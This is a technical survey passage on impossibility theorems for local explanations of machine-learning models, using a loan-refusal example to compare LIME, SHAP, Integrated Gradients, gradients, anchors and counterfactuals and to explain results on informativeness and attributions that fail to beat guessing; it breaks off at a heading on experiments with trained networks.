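# Impossibility theorems for local explanations of complex models

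## Local explanations and what an impossibility theorem says about them

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Demand for these explanations grew with neural networks and other models that have too many parameters for a person to read, and researchers developed general-purpose methods for producing them. Since 2019, a second line of work has produced impossibility theorems about these methods. Each theorem proves that a given kind of explanation cannot meet a given requirement when the model may be any member of a given set.

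### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications on two features, monthly income and existing debt. The bank grants the loan if the score is positive and refuses it if the score is negative. An applicant who earns 2,000 euros a month and owes 20,000 euros scores −2 and wants to know why.

The trained model, seen purely as a rule from inputs to outputs, is the *decision function* f. The applicant's data are the input x0. Suppose that, with income in thousands of euros and debt in tens of thousands, the rule is

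f = income − 4 × debt + income × debt

and that everyone who applies earns less than 4,000, so that debt always lowers the score, though by less at higher incomes. Then f(x0) = 2 − 8 + 4 = −2. Suppose also that applicants on average earn 3,000 and owe 10,000, and that income and debt are statistically independent. The average score is then 3 − 4 + 3 = 2.

The applicant sees none of this, but may know in advance that the bank uses a linear score or a small decision tree, for example, or only that f is some smooth function. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, express such knowledge as a *function class* F, the set of functions that the recipient of the explanation considers possible for f.

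If the bank published the formula, it would be giving a global explanation, which covers every input. A local explanation covers only x0. An explanation is *post-hoc* if someone computes it from f after training. The alternative is to train a model simple enough to read. Many local post-hoc explanations are *feature attributions*, which give each input feature a number.

### What each method gives the applicant

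The simplest attribution is the gradient explanation, which consists of the slopes of f at x0. Here the slopes are 3 for income and −2 for debt, and they describe only small changes. For example, an extra 100 euros of monthly income would add about 0.3 to the score, and 1,000 euros less debt would add about 0.2.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME draws perturbed inputs z, queries f at each, gives each a weight π(z) that falls with its distance from x0, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, by minimising

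Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is a simplified version of z and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, z′ records which words remain. For tables, the standard software cuts each feature into four bins and records whether z falls into the same bin as x0. The applicant therefore gets numbers for statements such as "income is in the lowest quarter". Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what these numbers converge to. When the neighbourhood is wide, each is p/(p − 1) times the gap between the average score inside the bin and the average score overall, where p is the number of bins. If the lowest quarter of incomes averages 2,000 euros and the highest quarter of debts averages 20,000, the average score is 0 in that income bin and 1 in that debt bin. LIME then returns 4/3 × (0 − 2), about −2.7, for income and 4/3 × (1 − 2), about −1.3,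 for debt.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule that game theorists use to share out winnings among players. Write v(S) for the average score when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the data. With d features in all, feature j gets the Shapley value

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

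where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. This is the average change in score when j joins the features already known, taken over all orders in which the features could arrive. For the applicant, v is 2 with nothing known, 0 with income known, 1 with debt known and −2 with both known. The two possible orders count equally:

- income: ½ × [(0 − 2) + (−2 − 1)] = −2.5
- debt: ½ × [(1 − 2) + (−2 − 0)] = −1.5

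The two values sum to −4, the applicant's score minus the average score. An attribution with this property is *complete*. LIME's two values also sum to −4 in this example, but only by coincidence. The function v can be defined in two ways. Observational SHAP lets the unknown features vary as they do among people who share the applicant's known values. Interventional SHAP, which Günther and colleagues describe as the version mainly used in practice, ignores the dependence between known and unknown features because the resulting average is easier to estimate. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

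Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from a defect of gradients. Take a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. At an input on the flat part the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for the climb. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up slopes along the straight line from a reference input x′, the *baseline*, to x0:

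IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x0 − x′))/∂x_j dα

The attributions are complete relative to f(x′), but they depend on the baseline x′. With the average applicant as baseline, income gets −2.5 and debt −1.5, the same as under SHAP. With a blank application as baseline, meaning no income and no debt, income gets +4 and debt −6. Income therefore counts against the loan under the first baseline and for it under the second, although both calculations are correct.

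Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule can disagree even when they share a baseline. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to x1, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". In the same paper, they argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to those claims, and offer different sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

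Two other methods don't assign a number to each feature. An *anchor* is a rule that defines a box around x0 in which most points get the same label as x0. Its coverage is the share of the data inside the box, and its precision is the share of those points that have x0's label. "Income at most 2,500 and debt at least 18,000" is a *perfect* anchor for the applicant, because the bank refuses everyone who satisfies it.

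A *counterfactual explanation* is another input that gets a different label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with European data-protection law in mind. A *strong* counterfactual is the nearest such input. If 1,000 euros of income counts as the same distance as 10,000 euros of debt, the applicant's strong counterfactual has an income of about 2,530 euros and a debt of about 17,100. It guarantees that no one closer to the applicant gets a loan. A *weak* counterfactual is any input with the other label, such as the average applicant, and it guarantees nothing about the points in between. Practical algorithms search locally for some nearby point, so they return weak counterfactuals, as Günther and colleagues point out.

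### The promise and the proven cases

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that LIME gives faithful explanations for "any classifier or regressor". In one example, a text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned an artefact of message headers, which accuracy figures alone would not have exposed. But Ribeiro and colleagues also caution that if f is highly non-linear even close to x0, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the fit on the perturbed samples and reporting it to the user.

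The methods provably work for much simpler functions. If f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w, which together with f(x0) determines the whole function. For independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP gives feature j the value w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), its weight times its distance from the average. (They print b as the starting value to which the attributions are added; it should be the average output, w·E[x] + b.) Someone who knows the averages can recover w_j by dividing, unless the applicant is exactly average in feature j, which makes the attribution zero whatever the weight. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found the same split for continuous inputs. Gradients return the weights, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in the form that compares against zero, return weight times input. They confirmed this on a linear regression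 that predicts countries' life expectancy.

LIME recovers the weights of a linear function only up to a separate multiplier for each feature, and that multiplier can be zero. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a slightly simplified version of LIME on f = 10x1 − 10x2, with eight further features that f ignores. LIME correctly gave those eight zero, but it gave the two active features about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. When they narrowed the neighbourhood parameter from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. In their analysis of the default software, they prove that each score is the true weight times a factor that depends on the bins. In one experiment, changing from four bins to five pushed all ten scores close to zero. The factor can also switch sign when an input crosses a bin boundary, much as SHAP's factor does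 when a feature passes its average. A user who ranks features by their scores can therefore get the order wrong even when the function is linear.

SHAP's guarantee also covers generalized additive models, which are sums of curves of any shape, one per feature, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d). Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that on such a model the SHAP value of feature j is exactly f_j(x_j), once each curve is shifted to average zero. This holds for interventional SHAP however strongly the features depend on each other, but observational SHAP needs independent features. In a test on census data, the values from the standard SHAP software lay almost exactly on the true curve. A single explanation gives only one point on each curve, so tracing the curves requires explanations for many applicants.

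The bank's rule is not additive, because it contains the term income × debt. Bordt and von Luxburg also show that in such cases SHAP divides each interaction evenly among the features involved. The applicant's −4 consists of −2 from income alone, −1 from debt alone and −1 from the combination, so SHAP gives −2.5 to income and −1.5 to debt. A purely additive rule with those contributions would have produced the same explanation, so the applicant cannot tell from the two numbers which kind of rule the bank uses.

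### How to read an impossibility theorem

The meaning of an impossibility theorem depends on which explanation methods it covers, which class of functions it applies to, which requirement the explanations fail to meet, and whether they fail for some function in the class or for all of them.

It is easiest to check which methods a theorem covers. A proof about complete attributions applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not to plain gradients or anchors.

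The function class alone can decide the outcome. An applicant who knows that f is linear can use the score and the gradient to calculate every other customer's score. But if the applicant assumes f is linear when it is actually the rule above, the calculation gives someone with an income of 3,500 and debts of 35,000 a score of −0.5, a refusal, while the true score is 1.75. The error comes from the assumption about F, since the gradient was accurate. Impossibility theorems usually hold for large function classes, and they are compatible with the positive results for linear and additive models.

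Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to f over some neighbourhood of x0, but differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. SHAP's neighbourhood consists of copies of x0 with some features switched off. These copies may lie far from x0, which is why Bordt and von Luxburg can say that SHAP does not approximate f near x0 at all. Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem: for any explanation that fits well on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least the distance between f and the class of simple models. This is a reason not to use an explanation outside the region it was made for. The theorem does not affect the fit on the first neighbourhood, and if f is itself a simple model, the distance is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

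Other theorems have the form "for this method there is a function in F on which it fails". A single function is enough to prove such a theorem, and the mathematician can design it for that purpose. The proof rules out a guarantee for the whole class, but we need measurements or narrower assumptions to learn how often the method fails on models that banks actually train.

Günther and colleagues prove the stronger result that gradient explanations are uninformative for every differentiable f with values between −1 and 1, including linear ones. Uninformative roughly means that the explanation leaves the set of remaining candidates for f as flexible as before. Even if the bank's score is linear, the gradient is uninformative to an applicant who must allow for any differentiable function, since f could have those slopes at x0 and do almost anything elsewhere. The result depends on which functions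 the applicant can rule out, so it holds even when the model is simple. The definition is still worst-case in one respect, because its measure of flexibility treats far-fetched candidates the same as plausible ones. An applicant with good reason to think wild functions improbable could still learn something from the gradient.

The theorems concern five demands on an explanation. It should be informative, narrowing down what f could be more than the prediction alone does. It should let the receiver predict behaviour, such as whether the score would rise with a higher income. It should be stable, so that two applicants with nearly identical data get nearly identical explanations. It should be faithful but simple, agreeing with f wherever it is meant to hold while being shorter than f. Finally, it should be checkable by people who do not trust the bank. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*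 (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies this last demand by letting an outside auditor collect decisions and their explanations and look for contradictions.

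## When an explanation is informative

In a paper first titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther and colleagues wanted to prove the conjecture that a decision function must be simple if it has useful local post-hoc explanations at every input. To prove it, they had to define "useful". Researchers had already proposed many criteria, such as faithfulness and stability, but a trivial explanation can satisfy both. Günther and colleagues therefore also required explanations to be informative, and defined that term precisely.

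### The definition

The applicant begins with the function class F. On hearing the score f(x0), they can discard every function in F that gives x0 a different score. This leaves

F_predict = { g in F : g(x0) = f(x0) }

Then the explanation arrives, and they can also discard every function that would have led to a different explanation:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x0) = E(f, x0) }

Some methods, such as anchors, allow several correct explanations of the same prediction. For these methods, F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the given explanation would be correct.

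An explanation is *trivial* if it excludes no functions in F and *non-trivial* if it excludes at least one. The second condition is easy to meet because, as Günther and colleagues note, anyone can add absurd functions to F for the explanation to exclude. They call an explanation *informative* only if the set of remaining functions is less complex than F.

Their measure is *Rademacher complexity*, a standard tool of learning theory, which captures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Draw n inputs x_1, …, x_n from the data and toss a coin for each, so that its label σ_i is +1 or −1. For a function g, average the products σ_i · g(x_i). The average is high if g is positive where the label is +1 and negative where it is −1. Take the best value that any function in the set G can reach, written sup, and average it over all samples and coin tosses:

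R_n(G) = E_x E_σ sup_{g in G} (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i)

A single function scores 0, because on average it agrees with the coin as much as it disagrees. If all functions take values between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the set contains a function for every possible pattern of labels. An explanation is informative if

R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict)

F_explain is part of F_predict, so its complexity can never be higher. An uninformative explanation therefore leaves the complexity exactly where it was.

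### The same gradient in two function classes

In an example with a single feature, the sample is one point x_1 (n = 1) drawn uniformly from the interval [−1, 1], and x0 = 0. In the first case, the receiver knows that f(x) = wx for some weight w between −1 and 1. All these functions are 0 at x0, so the prediction excludes none of them. If x_1 has label σ, then σ · w · x_1 is largest at w = 1 when x_1 and σ have the same sign, and at w = −1 when they don't. The largest value is |x_1|, which averages 1/2, so the complexity is 1/2. The gradient is w, so once the receiver has it, only f is left and the complexity falls to 0.

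Now suppose the receiver knows only that f is differentiable, takes values between −1 and 1, and has f(0) = 0. For any σ and any x_1 other than 0, some function of this kind equals σ at x_1, so the complexity is 1. The receiver then learns that the slope at 0 is 0.5 and discards every function with a different slope there. The remaining set still contains a function that leaves 0 with slope 0.5 and then bends to reach σ at x_1. If x_1 = 0.01 and σ = −1, the function has to bend sharply, but differentiability doesn't limit how sharply it can bend, so the complexity stays at 1.

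A larger sample does not change either conclusion. The complexity of the linear class before the explanation falls from 1/3 with two sample points to about 0.05 with a hundred, because one slope cannot fit many random labels. The complexity of the differentiable class stays at 1 for every sample size n. The definition fixes n in advance, and some of Günther and colleagues' positive results for other methods need n to be large enough.

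Whether an explanation counts as informative also depends on the exact formula for complexity. *Statistical Learning from Attribution Sets* (2026), for example, takes the absolute value of the sum. Then the single function f(x) = x has complexity 1/2, the same as the whole linear class, so its gradient would count as uninformative even though it identifies f completely.

Günther and colleagues chose Rademacher complexity because it takes the data distribution into account and mathematicians can compute or bound it for many classes. They measure the complexity of the set of candidates, not of f itself. This follows learning theory, where sets of functions have proved much easier to reason about than individual ones.

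### Tautologies, inventions and flat trees

Suppose the bank explains its refusal by repeating that the score was −2. Every function in F_predict gives the applicant that score and would have produced the same "explanation". The explanation is trivial because it rules out none of these functions.

An explanation that the bank invents without looking at f is also trivial, because the applicant would have received it whatever f was. The same is true of anything the bank computes from x0 and the data alone, such as the name of the applicant's largest feature or an estimate of which features vary together among similar people.

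Whether an explanation is informative depends on the rule that generates it, so the wording alone does not settle the question. "Your debt was too high" is trivial if the bank sends it to everyone it refuses. It can be informative if the bank sends it only when a lower debt would have led to a loan. The definition assumes that the receiver knows which rule is in use. An applicant who doesn't know the rule cannot tell whether the sentence has excluded anything.

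Gradients of decision trees are non-trivial but uninformative. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to single features, such as "Is income at most 2,000?", and assigns a fixed output to each combination of results. Günther and colleagues consider trees with at most three tests in a row. The output is constant between the thresholds, or cuts, so the gradient at x0 is zero unless x0 lies exactly on a cut, where the gradient doesn't exist. An applicant with an income of 2,000 euros who receives a gradient of zero can exclude the trees that cut at exactly 2,000.

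This doesn't lower the complexity, because for any random sample, every tree that the applicant has just excluded can be replaced by one in F_explain that fits the labels equally well. Raising the tree's cut from 2,000 to just below the next higher income in the sample produces this replacement. Everyone in the sample still gets the same answers, as does the applicant, and the new tree no longer cuts through x0. (The published proof allows a move in either direction, but lowering the cut could change the applicant's own score.) The best achievable fit is therefore the same before and after the explanation, for every sample.

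Narrowing F does not always make an explanation more informative. If the receiver already knows that f is linear with slope 1 in every feature, they learn nothing from its gradient.

Even under the stricter requirement, adding absurd functions to F can sometimes make an explanation informative. Suppose a receiver is certain that f(x) = x, so the gradient gives no new information. If the receiver adds −x to F without believing in it, the gradient lowers the complexity from 1/2 to 0 and becomes informative. Adding a function has no such effect in a class whose complexity is already 1. But for small classes, whether an explanation counts as informative depends on whether F contains only functions that the receiver takes seriously.

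### Faithful explanations that inform no one

Researchers usually want explanations to be faithful. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe a faithful explanation as one that is correct about which features the model relies on or, more generally, about what the model computes.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) turned this idea into two probabilities. *Consistency* is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. *Sufficiency* is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if the method would have explained that input differently. If a method explains the label "savannah" by the presence of a zebra, perfect sufficiency requires that all pictures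 with zebras get that label. Consistency can be computed for any type of explanation, whereas sufficiency suits rules. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on estimating treatment effects, reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

The tautology satisfies both measures perfectly. Every input given the explanation "the score is −2" has that score, and so does every input to which the statement applies. Dasgupta and colleagues require that people be able to check whether an explanation applies to an input, but anyone who can query the model can check this one.

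Other definitions of faithfulness are stricter. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) work with models that classify graphs, where an explanation is a part of the input graph. To test whether that part contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction, they measure how much the prediction changes when they perturb the rest of the graph and when they perturb the explanation itself. They combine the two results in a harmonic mean, so an explanation that fails completely on one cannot make up for it on the other. A restatement of the output is not part of the input, so their test does not apply to it. Günther and colleagues are therefore right to call the tautology "perfectly faithful" only under some definitions.

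They also present informativeness as more general than many versions of faithfulness, arguing that an explanation unrelated to f can never be informative. But an explanation can depend on f and still be wrong. Suppose the bank computes the gradient correctly, 3 for income and −2 for debt, and then reverses both signs before reporting it. Two functions with different gradients still get different explanations, so F_explain is unchanged and the explanation is just as informative. But an applicant who believes the reported signs will conclude that earning more lowers the score. Any reversible recoding leaves informativeness unchanged. An explanation can therefore be informative without being faithful, or faithful without being informative.

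Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not reveal how the phenomenon behind the data works. For example, a bank's explanations of its model cannot establish on their own that debt causes people to default.

### How much information, and for whom

The definition sorts explanations into informative and uninformative without measuring how much information they contain. An informative explanation may contain almost none. Return to the example with one sample point and suppose the receiver knows that the slope of f is never steeper than 1 and changes by at most β per unit of x. Let f be 0 everywhere. The prediction f(0) = 0 leaves a complexity of 1/2. After the receiver learns that the slope at 0 is zero, the complexity is

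1/2 − 1/(2β) + 1/(6β²)

for β of at least 1. With β = 1 it falls to about 0.17, but with β = 100 only to 0.495. The gradient is informative in both cases.

Günther and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the same kind of limit on how fast slopes can change, and leave to future work which values of β allow practically useful explanations. Their follow-up, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same definition and proposes that providers state the size of the region in which an explanation holds, because an explanation can be informative just because it covers a region too small to be useful.

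The definition also leaves open what the information is about and how anyone could extract it. Günther and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they do not have to decide which kind of information matters, and their negative results become more powerful. That argument is limited, because an explanation that is uninformative by this definition can still be useful to someone who has other facts to combine it with. Suppose the receiver knows only that f is differentiable and bounded, and then learns that f is even, meaning that f(−x) = f(x) for every x. A random sample almost never contains both a number and its negative, so even functions can still fit every pattern of labels. The complexity therefore stays at 1, and the explanation counts as uninformative. But a receiver who has seen the score at 0.3 now also knows the score at −0.3.

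Some critics would say that a local explanation should account for one decision and need not help anyone reconstruct f. Günther and colleagues reply that all practical methods also probe f at other inputs, so the resulting explanations necessarily restrict what f can be. They also doubt that a formal framework could judge explanations in isolation from one another. Their reply fits the case of the refused applicant, who usually also wants to know what would have happened with less debt, which is a question about another input.

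The definition does not take into account the person reading the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) instead evaluates an explanation by how much it improves the reader's decisions. In this framework, the reader may have information that the model lacks, as when a clinician can see the patient. Günther and colleagues answer that no way of presenting an explanation can add information it never contained. They consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

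This answer is convincing when the goal is information about f, but an explanation can also help people in other ways. Hullman and colleagues write an explanation as a function of the input and the prediction, and such explanations are trivial if the function is the same for every model. A note that points a busy clinician to the patient's most unusual blood value is trivial in this sense, but it might still lead to a better decision.

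The definition also assumes that the receiver works out every consequence of what they know. A developer who has all the parameters of a neural network knows which function it computes, so F contains only f and every explanation is trivial, even though nobody can read a large network's behaviour off its parameters. Günther and colleagues say that their results also apply to developers who debug their own models. That claim makes sense only if F stands for what the developer has understood about the model, which is much harder to write down than a function class.

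### Many explanations at once

An auditor will usually have more than one explanation to work with. In the first version of their paper, Günther and colleagues agree that the framework should cover this case, but claim that their negative results extend to it directly, so that if each explanation is uninformative, the whole collection is too, however large.

This is correct for gradients. Suppose someone has the gradients of f at a million inputs and otherwise knows only that f is differentiable and bounded. A random sample will, with probability 1, miss all million inputs, so each of them has a small neighbourhood that contains no sample point. Any function that matches the million predictions can be reshaped inside those neighbourhoods to have the required gradients, without changing its value at any sample point. Knowing the gradients therefore leaves the complexity unchanged. Günther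 and colleagues use similar constructions to prove that SHAP values are uninformative for some very large function classes, such as decision trees of unlimited depth. These constructions alter a function only where this doesn't affect its values on the sample.

However, the claim does not follow from the definition alone. Two explanations together leave only the functions compatible with both, and two very large sets of functions may have almost nothing in common. Let f be 0 everywhere on [−1, 1], with x0 = 0 and the same class of bounded differentiable functions. Suppose one explanation is that f is even and another is that f is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x). Each leaves a complexity of 1, because even functions can fit any labels on a random sample, and so can odd functions. But only the zero function is both even and odd, so together the two uninformative explanations reduce the complexity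 from 1 to 0 and identify f completely.

That example combines two methods, but a single method applied at several inputs can have the same effect. Let the inputs be all real numbers, with a data distribution that has a density, and let F contain the continuous functions with values between −1 and 1. The method reports whether f is symmetric about the explained input, meaning that moving the same distance left or right gives the same output. If f is constant, the answer is always yes. On its own, a yes at 0, 1 or √2 is uninformative. But symmetry about both 0 and 1 forces a function to repeat every 2 units, and symmetry about both 0 and √2 forces it to repeat every 2√2 units. A continuous function with both periods must be constant, so the three yes answers and the prediction determine f.

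Nobody offers explanations like these, and they do not undermine the result for gradients, but they do mean that each method needs its own proof. To prove that a method's explanations are uninformative, it is enough to show that the functions compatible with all of them together can still fit any labels on a random sample, since the complexity then remains at its maximum of 1. Where single explanations are informative, Günther and colleagues expect the number of explanations to matter. For example, a large enough collection should reveal whether a model uses a discriminatory feature, though they leave open how many explanations that would take.

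## Why attributions can do no better than guessing about a model's behaviour

An informative explanation narrows down what f could be, but it may not answer the reader's question. A refused applicant, for example, often wants to know whether their score would rise if they earned a little more. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for moderately rich function classes, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete and linear method can fail to answer such questions better than random guessing.

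### Turning the question into a test

If one feature varies by at most δ from its value at x0 while all other features stay fixed, the output follows a curve. The applicant wants to know, for example, whether that curve rises or falls. Let H0 be the set of functions in F that rise over this range and H1 the set of those that fall.

Someone who sees the attribution has to say whether f belongs to H0 or H1. They can use any decision rule, including a randomised one, and may know x0 and the baseline. The *specificity* of the rule is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all functions in H0, and its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all functions in H1.

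A person who ignores the explanation and answers H1 with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p. These always sum to 1, so a rule improves on guessing only if its sum is above 1, and a perfect rule has a sum of 2. Both measures are worst-case, so a rule that always fails on one function in each set scores 0 on both, however well it does on the rest.

Completeness means that the attributions sum to f(x0) minus the average output on the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP satisfy linearity. Observational SHAP satisfies it when the features are independent, but otherwise it can credit one feature for the effect of a related one.

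This is a stronger condition than requiring the attribution of f + g to equal the attribution of f plus that of g. For example, a method could give income the slope of f at x0 and give debt the rest of the required total. This method is complete and meets the weaker condition, yet we can read the slope for income directly from its attribution. The stronger condition excludes the method because debt's attribution depends on the income curve.

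### Two functions with the same attribution

With a single feature, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal the output at x0 minus the average output. These two values don't determine the model's slope.

With a uniform baseline on [−1, 1], the function f(x) = x has average 0, so its attribution at x0 = 0.5 is 0.5. A second function, g, equals 1 − x between 0.3 and 0.7, so it also has the value 0.5 at x0 but is decreasing there. This stretch is a fifth of the interval and g has mean 0.5 on it, so it adds 0.1 to the average of g. If g has mean −0.125 on the rest of the interval, the rest subtracts 0.1, the average is 0, and the attribution of g is also 0.5.

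One such g stays at about −0.304 from x = −1 to x = 0, climbs in a straight line to 0.7 at x = 0.3, and then follows 1 − x down to 0 at x = 1. Either function is simple enough for a neural network with two hidden ReLU units to compute exactly on this interval. ReLU units are a common type that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

Suppose a user's rule is to answer "falling" with probability q when the attribution is 0.5. The user is then right for g with probability q and for f with probability 1 − q. The sensitivity is therefore at most q and the specificity at most 1 − q, so they sum to at most 1. Telling the user the prediction would not help, because f and g both predict 0.5.

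The same construction works for other attributions. Raising or lowering the curve away from x0, while leaving it unchanged near x0, changes the average and can give the attribution any value. Any behaviour near x0 can therefore occur with any attribution, so the argument about q applies to any two behaviours, not only to rising and falling.

Adding more features does not help the user. Suppose the model is a sum of one-feature curves, and we replace one feature's curve, f, with g. By linearity, the attributions of all the other features stay the same. The changed feature's attribution is still 0.5, so both models have identical attributions. Because these models are additive, SHAP returns the exact height of each feature's curve, but that height does not determine whether the curve rises.

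### What the proof needs

The proof requires a function class in which f can change far from x0 without changing near it. Linear functions do not allow this, and with a linear model an applicant can get the slope by dividing the attribution by the distance from the average. Neural networks allow it, and so do generalized additive models with flexible curves, even though people often recommend these models because they are easy to read. Whether training makes functions like g improbable is a separate empirical question.

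Limiting the range of outputs does not restore the lost information. Suppose that f must stay between −1 and 1, as a rescaled probability would. In the example, the values outside the neighbourhood can still move the average anywhere between −0.7 and 0.9, so the attribution can lie anywhere between −0.4 and 1.2. Both rising and falling functions can produce any attribution in that range.

The impossibility result also requires the baseline to give some weight to inputs outside the neighbourhood. If it does not, the attribution can be useful. For a one-feature function with the single point x0 − δ as baseline, the attribution is f(x0) − f(x0 − δ), exactly the change in output over that step. The usual baselines, such as a black image or the average customer, are far from most inputs. Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution, as it did for the refused applicant's income.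 The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this as a modelling choice and not strictly as a failure. That is a fair reading, but questions about behaviour near x0 then require a baseline near x0.

### Advice to applicants and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to *recourse*, the problem of telling people how to change their data to get a better outcome. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives a simple example. A model computes x1 − x2², where the two features are independent, and an applicant has x2 = 4. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x2² is 13 and the Shapley value of x2 is 13 − 16 = −3. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The slope at the applicant's own value is −8 in both cases, so an applicant who increased x2 because its Shapley value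 was +12 would lower their score.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes lenders that use attributions in this way, meeting legal duties to explain credit decisions by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In its example of a refused applicant, SHAP highlights age and past late payments, which the applicant cannot change, and other features that would not alter the decision if changed. The paper proposes ranking features by the probability that changing each one alone would produce the desired prediction. Its example model is a logistic regression, whose slopes anyone can read from the weights, so the problem here has little to do with rich function classes. Attributions computed from f cannot account for which features a person is able to change.

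Attributions also fail to show whether f responds to a feature at all near x0, which developers want to know when they suspect a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Suppose f equals 0.5 everywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and averages 0 overall. The feature then gets an attribution of 0.5 at x0 = 0.5, although changing it within that range has no effect. A feature can also get an attribution of zero when f does respond to it. For example, if f(x) = x and its average is 0, the attribution at x0 = 0 is zero, although any change in the feature changes the output.

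"Spurious" can also mean that a feature has no statistical association with the target, which even perfect knowledge of f is not enough to establish. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses such features, called *suppressor variables*, which a model may still use, for instance to cancel noise. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it relies on a variable that is unrelated to the signal. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and plain gradients all give such variables non-zero scores. These scores are correct about the model, but they don't show that the variable predicts the target.

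### Where the gradient succeeds

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient solves a task that complete, linear methods do not. The user has to distinguish functions whose output barely changes with a feature (H0) from functions whose output changes clearly (H1). The change is measured as the largest change in output within distance δ of x0, divided by δ. This ratio is at most ε/2 in H0 and more than ε in H1.

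The gradient is enough to tell H0 from H1 if δ is small enough. Suppose that slopes change by at most β per unit of x. Over a distance δ, the ratio then differs from the size of the slope at x0 by at most βδ/2. If δ is at most ε/(2β), this difference is at most ε/4, so every function in H0 has a slope of at most 3ε/4 in size at x0, and every function in H1 has a steeper one. The user can therefore always answer correctly by comparing the size of the gradient with 3ε/4. SHAP still does no better than guessing, provided that f can change enough elsewhere.

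Günther and colleagues' result that gradients are uninformative is consistent with this, because their receiver must allow for functions that bend arbitrarily sharply, and no fixed δ is small enough for all such functions.

Integrated Gradients was designed to satisfy completeness because the gradient gives a feature no credit where the function is flat. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a method cannot both satisfy completeness and reflect local behaviour. Let f be 1 when x1 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and let both features be negative at the baseline, so that f is 0 there. At an input well inside the positive region, small changes to the features do not affect f. A method that reflects local behaviour must therefore give both features zero, but completeness requires their attributions to sum to 1.

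### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the failure occurs, which depends on the family of functions and on x0. For example, let f(x) = ax + bx², draw a and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and keep the uniform baseline on [−1, 1]. The attribution at x0 is a·x0 + b·(x0² − 1/3), and the slope is a + 2b·x0. The two have opposite signs in about 30% of cases at x0 = 0.5, 18% at 0.9, and 47% at 0.1, which is close to the average input. At 0.1, the attribution is therefore only slightly better than guessing. For these functions, the attribution does contain some information about the sign of the slope, but probably too little for an applicant to rely on.

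When the input is below average, the sign of the attribution is wrong more often than it is right. At x0 = −0.5, it is wrong in about 70% of cases. Linear models illustrate the reason. In these models, SHAP equals the slope times the distance from the mean, so a feature that raises the score gets a negative attribution for someone below the mean. A careful user can correct for this by reversing the sign. The theorem accounts for such corrections because it covers every decision rule, including those that use x0 and the baseline.

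### Experiments on trained networks

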